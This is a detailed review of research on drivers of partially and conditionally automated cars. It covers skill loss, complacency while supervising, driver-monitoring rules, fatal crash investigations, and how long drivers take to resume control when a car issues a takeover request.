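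The Center for Automotive Research's *Impact of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Driver Skills*, a review of earlier studies, reports that people drive worse just after a stretch of automated driving, but says only that prolonged use of automation "may cause" a loss of skills.

Gan and Gan describe a medical study that is closer to the test that drivers need. It looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors search for growths that could become cancerous. After several centres introduced AI to help find these growths, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Spotting a growth is a little like spotting a hazard on the road, since both depend on noticing something easy to overlook. But the study was observational, so the rate may have fallen because the doctors tried less hard without the AI or saw different kinds of patients.

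Experiments on drivers directly support the short after-effects, but lasting decay is mainly extrapolated from other skills. That extrapolation is reasonable for fine vehicle control and perhaps for judgement. For hazard perception, much depends on whether the driver keeps watching the road.

### What drivers think has happened to them

Some Tesla users believe they have lost driving skill. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, who had used Autopilot for more than two years on average. Nineteen described losing skill, or feeling uncomfortable or out of control in an ordinary car. The interviewers asked broadly about experiences, benefits and risks, so others may have felt the same without mentioning it.

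These people mostly described discomfort. One drove a friend's car on a road trip and was so frightened that looking away from the road felt impossible. That driver was paying attention, though, and may have driven well. Another felt out of control going downhill in a conventional car because it didn't slow down the way a Tesla does when the driver lifts off the accelerator. This is a difference between electric and petrol cars and has little to do with automated steering.

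Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers, some of whom had hardly used their cars' driver assistance. Participants reported getting worse at braking, steering and parking, but many of their examples concerned parking sensors and rear-view cameras. One man said that his wife could no longer reverse-park properly when a garage lent her a car without a camera. Losing parking skills would also do the least harm, since drivers park at walking pace.

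In a 2025 survey by the AA Driving School in Britain, two in five drivers believed that assistance technology had contributed to a decline in driving standards (Visavadia, 2025, *Motorists' fury as rollout of new car technology impacts driving standards*). About a third said they were not confident driving without lane-keeping assistance, and 29% said the same of cruise control. The survey measured opinion and confidence but did not test how the respondents drove.

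Confidence is a poor guide to skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. The drivers in Louw and colleagues' experiment seemed unaware that they were following more closely. Drivers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, since someone who feels nervous in an unfamiliar car may blame a loss of skill. Interviews can suggest what researchers should measure, but they can't replace before-and-after driving tests.

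### Whether ordinary driving is practice enough

Most owners still drive by hand some of the time, which may limit skill loss, but the amount varies widely. An owner who covers 12,000 miles a year and automates half of them still drives 6,000 miles by hand, while one whose car handles 99 miles in every 100 drives only 120. Nobody knows where between these figures a driver's skills would start to suffer. Evidence from the short-haul pilots suggests that regular practice can do much to preserve skills even in people who also use automation, but those pilots landed an aircraft every other day on average, whereas an owner who drives 120 miles a year by hand averages 10 miles a month.

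The reply is strongest for everyday skills, because people who automate only their motorway trips still use those skills in town. Town driving won't teach them to recover from a skid at 70 mph, but neither would driving every trip manually, because drivers seldom face such emergencies. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in real cars by Duncan, Williams and Brown, who warned against assuming that average experienced motorists have adequate skills just because they once mastered them. Automation can't take away much emergency practice, since drivers get so little anyway, but it may still make them worse at taking over if it weakens the basic handling skills that emergency manoeuvres depend on.

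An unreliable system can give drivers practice. In 2022, Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed a Tesla user who had taken over from an early version of Full Self-Driving 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Several interviewees thought that constantly supervising Full Self-Driving kept them better prepared to intervene than Autopilot did. Drivers get less of this practice as the system improves.

Lack of skill is a greater concern among people who learn to drive in highly automated cars. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on hand-flying assumed that pilots had mastered it first, and might not hold if airlines reduced that part of training. A new driver whose car steers itself from the first week lacks the skill that a long-time driver such as Joan Spalding may have. One of the Australian participants said that new drivers need to learn without the systems to understand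 what to do when they aren't there.

An unassisted driving test would set a minimum level of skill, but learners need many more hours of practice after the test to become good drivers, and automation could replace that practice. The problem may also grow slowly and stay hidden for years, while most owners of automated cars are people who learned to drive in ordinary ones.

### Practice, training and cars that teach

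Gan and Gan list US rules that require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to practise regularly. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Ordinary driving licences have no comparable condition. Regulators could require one for owners of Level 3 cars, but they would need a way to check it, and drivers could meet a mileage quota on empty roads without practising harder driving.

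Even in aviation, authorities have struggled to track how much pilots practice flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more. Three years later a government auditor found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and had limited means of knowing how often they did it.

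Practice also has to match the skill. Casner told Inside Science that reasoning and troubleshooting are a matter of "use it or lose it," but in his own experiment, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar faults, which teaches pilots to handle those faults but not to work out new ones. Drivers who practised the same staged takeover every year might have the same problem.

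Drivers will probably choose to practise less as cars become more reliable, because they will see less reason to. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays both for an automated checker and for keeping its staff able to find errors without it. In one example with invented numbers, a better checker raises the share of errors caught in normal running from 86.8% to 99.3%. The organisation then stops paying for practice, and when the checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with the 75% they would have caught with the less accurate checker. The model concerns organisations, but car owners face a similar choice between a dull hour of manual driving and a relaxing hour as a passenger.

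Engineers are also trying to build assistance that leaves people more skilled. Ordinary shared control blends the driver's steering with the computer's, so learners may credit themselves with a good turn that the computer made. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed a system that looks for situations from which a learner has something to gain. For each situation it estimates:

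**room to learn = expected score with help − expected score without help**

Help makes little difference when a situation is so easy that the learner doesn't need it, or so hard that they would do badly even with it. In between are situations the learner can handle with help but not yet alone. The system guides the learner towards these situations while still trying to complete the task safely, and it reduces its help there so that learners can see the results of their own actions. For example, a learner on a racetrack may take a bend well but struggle after drifting wide, so they most need to practise recovering from that position.

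The researchers tried this with 60 learners in simulated racing and parallel parking. With it, learners' unassisted driving improved up to seven times as much as with ordinary blended assistance, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised with no help.

The experiment shows that a car can help people drive without hindering their learning. But its subjects were learners, so it doesn't show that experienced drivers would keep their skills over months of automated commuting. This kind of help would also be harder to use on public roads, because a car can't let its driver drift wide on a real bend for practice. It could more safely let the driver park, or drive a quiet stretch of road in good weather, but neither would prepare the driver for a skid.

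## Inattention while supervising a reliable car

A driver loses skill over months or years but can stop paying attention within minutes. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. It can affect drivers who have lost no skill. A driving instructor who looks down at a phone while the car steers still knows how to brake but will start braking too late.

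Fatigue and deliberate misuse can both look like complacency from outside. A tired driver can't stay alert, whereas a complacent one could but sees no reason to, so sleep helps only the tired driver. Misuse means knowingly breaking the rules, for example by climbing into the back seat, while complacent drivers often believe they are supervising well enough. Complacency and misuse can overlap, because picking up a phone is a choice, but a driver who has done it many times without harm may no longer see it as a risk.

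Complacency is mainly a problem at Level 2, since Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away.

### Two fatal crashes

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Neither the car's collision warning nor its automatic emergency braking activated.

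In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, gave two causes for the crash. The truck driver failed to give way, and the car driver didn't react because he was relying too heavily on the automation. The NTSB added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods, against Tesla's guidance. According to Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was active. His failure to react to the truck is stronger evidence of inattention than his hands being off the wheel, since a driver can watch the road without holding the wheel.

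On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel whose job was to supervise it. The car's computer detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber relied on the operator to step in if a collision was imminent, and had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking towards her phone, near the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

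The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) ruled out operator fatigue, impairment, inexperience and poor knowledge of the system. The operator had been supervising the car in autonomous mode for only 19 minutes and was on her second lap of an established test route. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for doing too little about that risk. The pedestrian contributed to the crash by crossing away from a crosswalk, and drugs may have affected her judgement.

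IIHS researcher Ian Reagan said in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash whose investigation the institute had seen. These cases show that complacency can kill, including when the supervisor is paid, but they can't show how often supervisors miss a failure, because crash investigators don't examine the drives on which somebody noticed the car's mistake and corrected it.

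### Why a reliable car is hard to watch

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that complacency occurs when tasks people must do by hand compete for attention with the automated one. Drivers therefore tend to answer a text message instead of watching a car that seems to need no help.

Rare failures make this worse because drivers learn from what happens when they look away. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its driver, travelling at 60 mph, looks at a phone for 4 seconds once a minute. The driver will look away about 10,000 times between errors, and at most one or two of those glances can coincide with an error. Nearly all of the driver's experience therefore suggests that looking away is safe. But the driver spends one-fifteenth of the time looking at the phone, so the next error has a 1 in 15 chance of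 beginning during a glance.

Seeing the car fail restores attention, but perhaps not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people use a Level 3 system in a simulator, with YouTube videos available on a tablet. On one drive, the car swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. People's trust fell at once but recovered fully later in the drive. They watched the road more during the failure but less again as soon as it ended, although the researchers had expected them to stay wary for longer. They also watched the road more on a drive in heavy rain, so they were responding to danger they could see, and a silent failure on a clear day gives no visible sign of danger.

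A driver who checks the road less often also knows less about the traffic. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, found that awareness of the situation got worse under automation when drivers took up other tasks. Drivers may not notice this loss, which would leave them little reason to look up more often. Downes describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those using automation rated their awareness higher than the people who were driving did, but they travelled further before reacting both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car signalling a turn, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

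The same pattern appears in experiments on other kinds of automated work. More automation generally improves people's performance while it works, but worsens it when the automation fails and they have to do the task themselves. The drop is larger when the automation chooses what to do, as a self-steering car does, than when it only supplies information. However, results vary between experiments, most participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex systems, so the effect on drivers needs to be studied directly.

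### The Munich experiment

If seeing a car reach its limits keeps drivers watchful, people who have never seen this should cope worse when the car fails without warning. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this. At the Technical University of Munich, 45 people each made five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, with one or two days' break between them. The car steered, controlled its speed, and responded correctly to traffic lights and pedestrians. Before every drive, the researchers reminded people that they had to monitor the car and the road. They also asked them to imagine going home after a busy day and to make the journey as comfortable as possible. A tablet with a quiz and videos was within reach.

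The car handled everything for 22 of the participants. For the other 23, it reached its limits five times per drive, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain. Each time, it issued a takeover request and switched itself off 4 seconds later.

About 19 minutes into the final drive, the car failed without warning for every driver. A construction barrier blocked the lane, and a sign ahead of it set a limit of 10 km/h. The car responded to neither, and its display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, a driver passing the sign had 5.79 seconds until impact, which the researchers considered enough for an attentive driver.

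| | No limits before the failure | Five limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including crashes | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The people who had met limits reacted significantly faster (p = 0.039). The near-collision counts are weaker evidence. If the two groups were equally safe, a gap at least as wide as 8 in 22 against 4 in 23 would occur by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). The difference between two crashes and one is very weak evidence.

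The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the car's limits. Nkusi and colleagues ran the two halves of the experiment months apart and didn't assign people to groups at random. The second group trusted the car less before its first drive. About 35% of that group drove every day, compared with 14% of the first.

It is also uncertain whether the faster group was watching more closely. Its members had received at least 20 takeover requests by the final drive, so they may have been faster because they had more practice at taking over. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time. The second group spent more of that time looking at the instrument panel and less looking at other things, such as the tablet. It also seems to have made fewer long glances away from the road. But looking at the panel would not have helped its members spot a failure that the panel didn't display.

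The result supports a limited version of the claim that a more reliable car has a worse human backup. When engineers remove a car's known limits, they also remove regular reminders that it can fail. The experiment can't show that drivers got worse over the five drives, because nobody faced the silent failure on the first one. Even at face value, the share of people who came close to crashing only about doubled, from 17% to 36%. If missed failures rose in the same proportion, a car would still become safer overall as long as its dangerous failures fell by more than about half.

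Three of the 45 people crashed, a miss rate of 1 in 15. With so few people, the true rate for this situation could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 70 to nearly 1 in 5. By the earlier miss-rate formula, a car would need to average between about 3,600 and nearly 50,000 miles between dangerous failures to match human drivers, a range too wide to settle how reliable a car must be. The participants were also mostly young men in a simulator. In the group that had met no limits, glances away seem to have grown shorter again on the last drive, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong yet and people expected something to happen before the end. Owners on an ordinary commute wouldn't have that reason to expect trouble.

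### What drivers do over several weeks

Researchers can film drivers on real roads as they get used to a system, but they can't stage a crash. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent a Volvo S90 to ten volunteers in the Boston area. Its Pilot Assist system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. The longer people used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

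Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, reanalysed those ten drivers as group A and added two new groups. The fuller manuscript, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives the share of time on major roads that people spent on activities needing their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming:

| | Group A (10 people) | Group B (10 people) | Group C (9 people) |
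|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Driving by hand, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Total hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but less careful by the end. This looks like a typical case of growing complacency. Group C was distracted from the start and changed little. The reason isn't clear, because the groups differed in several ways. Volvo had updated the software between groups. The researchers had stressed the system's limitations when training groups A and B, but its benefits when training group C. Group C also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups.

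The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because group A used Pilot Assist for only about one hour in total in the second two weeks, and group B for even less. IIHS reports that after a month the original ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the beginning, but in the later tables 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds when driving manually in the same two weeks. The odds were about ten times as high as in the first two weeks of Pilot Assist. Hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist, and 6.2% of an hour is less than four minutes.

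Comparing automated driving to manual driving is also a problem when drivers choose between them. People tend to switch the system off and put their phones down in heavy traffic or bad weather, so automation can appear to cause distraction that comes from easier conditions.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, avoided this problem by telling drivers not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Thirty commuters in Utah each drove one of five partially automated models for six to eight weeks. They showed more signs of fatigue, such as yawning and drooping eyelids, with automation than when they had chosen to drive by hand, but there was no significant difference between automation and the days when they had to drive by hand. The same was true of texting. Listening to the radio was the only activity that clearly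 increased with automation compared with the days when automation was not allowed.

Phone use rose over the weeks whether or not the automation was on. Drivers may have been getting used to the borrowed car or the camera. Group C in the Boston study also became more distracted when driving by hand. Some of what looks like complacency towards automation could therefore be drivers getting used to the study conditions.

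The Utah study is good evidence against a large, general increase in tiredness or phone use, but weaker evidence against complacency, because a driver can neglect the road without yawning or texting. The cars' warnings suggest that some did. Most of the models warned drivers who put too little pressure on the steering wheel, and one warned drivers who looked away from the road. These warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Some drivers hardly ever received one, while others received several a minute and treated them as a nuisance they could silence with a light touch on the wheel.

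Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation and others did not. Attention seems to depend a good deal on the driver, the system and the road, so it is risky to assume a single miss rate for all supervisors.

### Cameras that watch the driver

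Carmakers and regulators try to counter complacency by having the car monitor its driver. Early systems mostly checked for hands on the wheel. In the second fortnight, the cameras never recorded group B drivers with both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist, so a steering-wheel sensor would have detected little wrong. Yet for a quarter of their time with Pilot Assist on, they were eating, grooming or doing something else that needed their eyes and hands.

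UN Regulation 171 requires partially automated cars to monitor where the driver is looking. It applies to new types of car in countries that use the UN rules. The car may use head position if it can't track the eyes. According to Nkusi and colleagues, it must warn a driver who looks away for more than 5 seconds. Drivers who keep watching the road are allowed to take their hands off the wheel.

The simulated car in Munich followed this rule and added a stricter one from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. It also warned drivers who looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. Drivers who ignored the warnings got more urgent ones, then an instruction to take control, and finally a notice that the system was shutting down. Three people still crashed, and nine others nearly crashed.

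That could happen partly because a driver who looked down just as the car passed the speed sign could keep looking down for 5 seconds without breaking the single-glance rule. The driver would then have 0.79 seconds, or less than 7 metres at 30 km/h, to understand the problem and stop. After a 5-second warning, a driver could reset the system by looking at the road for a fifth of a second. Five seconds is a very long time on a street where a pedestrian can step out from behind a van, though it may be a tolerable limit on an empty motorway.

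Every driver in the experiment was monitored, so without a comparison group it can't show that monitoring is useless. Monitoring may well be why drivers' total time looking away stayed at about 20% instead of climbing. Nkusi and colleagues suggest making it stricter in cities. The car could count glances longer than about one second and warn drivers earlier if their glances were getting longer. They also recommend that cars announce possible limits too often rather than too seldom. This might keep drivers alert, but the warnings in Utah suggest that people can get used to frequent alerts and dismiss them without thinking.

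A more basic limitation is that cameras can measure where a driver's eyes are pointing, but not whether the driver has understood what is there. A driver who faces forward while thinking about work would pass the test. Monitoring can reduce the miss rate by eliminating the longest lapses, but the driver still has to notice the barrier.

### Whether partial automation changes crash rates

Inattention matters here because it may cause crashes. About 28% of newly registered vehicles worldwide had partial automation in 2024, according to figures that Nkusi and colleagues cite. If supervising these cars made driving much safer or much more dangerous, the difference should eventually appear in insurance claims.

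Based on insurance claims and field tests, the 2020 IIHS article reports that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead, may have safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Adding lane centring, which turns a Level 1 system into Level 2, showed no similar benefit. This doesn't show that lane centring is harmful, since it may make little difference, or it may prevent some crashes while inattention causes others. The result also predates the supervised systems that now steer through city streets, so it doesn't show how safe those are.

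Tesla's own published figures show fewer crashes per mile with its supervised system on than for US drivers in general. This comparison can make the system look safer than it is. Cooper and colleagues found that people used automation less in poor driving conditions, so the miles driven with the system on are probably easier than average. Teslas are also newer than most cars on the road and have automatic emergency braking. Reagan and colleagues note that cars with crash-avoidance features of this kind have consistently fewer crashes, and those features work without the driver handing over the steering.

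A company that counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag can't fairly compare its total with police reports, which include many milder crashes. It must also count crashes that happen just after the driver takes over. Otherwise, if a driver notices the car's mistake and takes over a second too late, the crash will be counted as manual even though the system failed.

Even a fair figure would measure the car and its current supervisors together. It wouldn't show whether those supervisors would stay as watchful if the car made errors one-tenth as often.

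Crash reports alone can't settle the matter, because calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the system on. The NTSB listed the lack of such data among the safety issues in its 2017 report on the Florida crash. The best design would be a larger version of the Utah study, comparing the same drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with the automation switched off on random days. It would have to be enormously larger, because Cooper and colleagues analysed only 124 hours of automated driving, or roughly 8,000 miles at motorway speed. At the average human rate of about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, that much driving would produce about 0.03 crashes.

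## Handing control back to the driver

A driver who has stopped watching the road may still be a useful backup if the car gives enough warning. Level 3 (conditional) automation relies on this. Whether it works depends on how long drivers need to take over and on what counts as having taken over.

### From the warning to stable driving

Suppose a driver is watching a film while the car drives itself at 110 km/h, and the car detects a closed lane ahead. The car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the display. The driver looks up, puts both hands on the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. The driver must then find out what is wrong and where the other cars are, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and carry out the maneuver. Speed and steering become steady only after that.

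These steps overlap, and the physical ones come early. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) had 17 Volvo employees play a tablet game on a test track while a researcher drove the car from hidden controls in the back seat. Most had their hands on the wheel within 2 seconds of the request to take over. They tended to look at the car's display before the road. On average, they switched the automation off after about 3 seconds.

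Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver touches the wheel. Touching the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one, so it is little evidence that the driver has understood the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, therefore measures takeover time up to the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way down.

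The driver's first reaction is only the start of taking back control. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite an on-road study in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to get back to watching the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving. A quick reaction can also be a bad one, since drivers with very little time tend to overreact.

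### How long drivers take

The standard figures for takeover time come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, which covered 129 studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. These means don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over after non-urgent requests.

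The following results give an idea of what makes a difference. All but the last come from experiments that Liang and colleagues collected. Only times within a row are comparable, because the results come from different experiments.

| What the researchers varied | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Time budget of 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |
| Light or heavy traffic | 2.58 and 3.52 s |
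| No other task or a phone conversation, in light traffic | 2.58 and 2.76 s |
| Younger or older drivers, while reading | 3.61 and 4.33 s |
| 4.5 or 14 minutes of automated driving (Pipkorn and colleagues) | 2.91 and 3.53 s |

Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, so a slower takeover isn't necessarily worse. The effect of age is doubtful, because another experiment found no significant difference between younger and older drivers, and the meta-analysis found no consistent difference. The meta-analysis did find that people responded faster when they weren't holding a device, and when the car combined a visual signal with sound or vibration.

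The effect of the longer automated spell may come mostly from the buttons drivers had to press. They had to hold two down for 0.6 seconds, and after the long spell four people let go too early and had to try again. Without those four, the average time drops from 3.53 to 3.12 seconds. But the long spell lasted only 14 minutes. Pipkorn and colleagues mention two simulator studies with spells of 50 minutes or an hour, and in both, people drove worse afterwards than after shorter spells.

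The speed and quality of a takeover also depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) put 57 drivers in a simulator travelling at 100 km/h and gave them 7 seconds to avoid a crash site. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster. How well they then drove depended more on their spare capacity, meaning how far their abilities exceeded what the situation demanded.

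Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended budget was on average 6 seconds longer than the takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the budget is for what happens after the driver first acts. But if the warning comes very early, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

### What a few seconds are worth at 110 km/h

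At 110 km/h a car covers about 30.6 metres a second. A driver who first acts after the average 2.72 seconds has by then travelled 83 metres. If the car keeps its speed until then and something blocks the lane at the end of the time budget, the driver has this much room:

| Time budget | Distance to the obstacle at the request | Distance left when the driver acts | Braking needed to stop in time |
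|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 122 m | about 40 m | about 12 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | 214 m | about 130 m | about 3.6 m/s² |
| 10 seconds | 306 m | about 220 m | about 2.1 m/s² |

With a time budget of 4 seconds, the average driver would have to brake at 12 m/s² to stop before the obstacle. Ordinary tyres can't do that even on a dry road, so the driver has to steer around the obstacle and hope that the next lane is free. Seven seconds allow firm braking, and 10 seconds allow gentle braking. A driver who needs 6 seconds to act has about 30 metres left before the obstacle with a 7-second budget and about 120 metres with a 10-second budget.

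### An urgent takeover in a simulator

Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, tested what happens when drivers have too little time to take over. They analysed data from 88 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 130 km/h for 13 minutes while participants pressed a button whenever a number appeared in a stream of letters. Some saw the letters on the windscreen and others on a tablet near the gear lever. For about half the participants, the car also handed back control for 30 seconds four times, in easy situations.

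Then two crashed vehicles appeared behind a curve, 175 metres ahead, and the car issued an urgent request to take over, with 4.8 seconds left before it reached them. People who had looked at the windscreen and had also driven now and then steered more smoothly than people who had done neither, and switched the automation off 0.55 seconds sooner, a difference of 20 metres at that speed. Driving now and then didn't significantly reduce the time people took to put their hands on the wheel, but it did make them start the manoeuvre sooner, which is another reason not to rely on the first reaction as a measure.

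Eight of the 88 crashed, spread about evenly over the four groups. The faster reactions did not visibly prevent crashes, but eight crashes are too few to tell whether they helped. The researchers deliberately gave drivers unrealistically little time, so the result is best read as a crash rate for very late warnings, about 1 in 11 (plausibly roughly 4% to 17%). At that rate, a car that gave one such warning about every 23,000 miles would match the human rate of about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles from these crashes alone. Crashes at 130 km/h are also much worse than most police-reported crashes.

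### Simulators and real roads

Takeovers look better on the test track than in simulator studies, which had found late and rough steering after automation. Pipkorn and colleagues had the car issue a takeover request 9 to 11 seconds before it reached a set of cones that imitated roadworks, at 60 to 70 km/h. Nobody crashed, and drivers began steering around the cones slightly earlier than when they had driven by hand throughout. They also drove a little faster and accelerated harder.

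These drivers had practised the course and had 5 to 7 seconds to get ready before the cones came into view. In most of the simulator studies, the warning and the obstacle appear together. Pipkorn and colleagues leave open whether the real car, the practice or the extra time mattered.

The review by Liang and colleagues makes a comparison with a similar weakness. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. But people who test automated cars on public roads are there to supervise them, and are not watching films.

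Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road experiment in which people responded faster than in simulators, so simulators probably overstate drivers' response times somewhat. But both kinds of experiment may make drivers seem more capable than they are, because participants know that a request is coming. Researchers can't stage a likely crash at 130 km/h on a real motorway, so the evidence on the most dangerous takeovers comes almost entirely from simulators.

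### Takeovers in everyday driving

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driving system that can also record what a car's own system does. They studied 6,206 of them closely, excluding those where the driver just wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. The data show what happens after a driver takes over, but not how quickly people respond to a Level 3 warning, because all the takeovers involved Level 2 systems and drivers often stepped in without being asked.

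In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The usual measure of danger is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision fell lower in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the closing conflicts were still unresolved after 5 seconds.

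Much of this is physics. A car that is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second will hit it in 4 seconds if neither changes speed. The time to collision keeps falling until the driver is braking 2.5 m/s² harder than the car in front, and it takes time to move a foot to the pedal and build up that much braking. An attentive driver who had been steering throughout would face the same delay, so the numbers aren't evidence that automation made these drivers worse. They do show that the danger often peaks after the handover, even for drivers who were probably already watching the road. A Level 3 driver who has just looked up from a film is less prepared to respond.

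### How driving examiners used a Level 3 car

Bazilinskyy and colleagues wanted to know what a good Level 3 driver would do, so they asked eight Dutch professionals who train driving examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault at a dummy steering wheel, with a live view of the road on a screen, while a hidden driver in front took the car through real traffic jams. The researchers told the professionals they didn't have to watch the road while the system was on.

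The drivers still kept watch, checking the mirrors and looking all around the car when a request to take over came. They also wanted to know the reason for a request, and when they saw none they looked for one, which takes attention away from driving. Over the experiment they received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and took over another 43 times without being asked, often because the car was leaving such a large gap that they thought it would annoy other drivers.

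In effect, the examiners treated a Level 3 car as a Level 2 car. One put this down to professional habit, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. The examiners were also thinking aloud for a researcher, so their behaviour is better used as a standard for drivers than as a prediction of what drivers will do. The controls were dummies, so the study didn't test anyone's actual driving. Still, if using a Level 3 car well means watching the road, that is awkward for Level 3, because customers are paying not to have to watch it.

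### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems in the more than 50 countries and other parties that have signed up to it. It allows these systems only on roads, such as motorways, that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop.

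When the system can't continue, it must issue a takeover request and keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop by itself, except after a severe fault. It then switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without relying on the driver. BMW Group describes the same sequence for its own system, with visual and acoustic signals followed by a controlled standstill.

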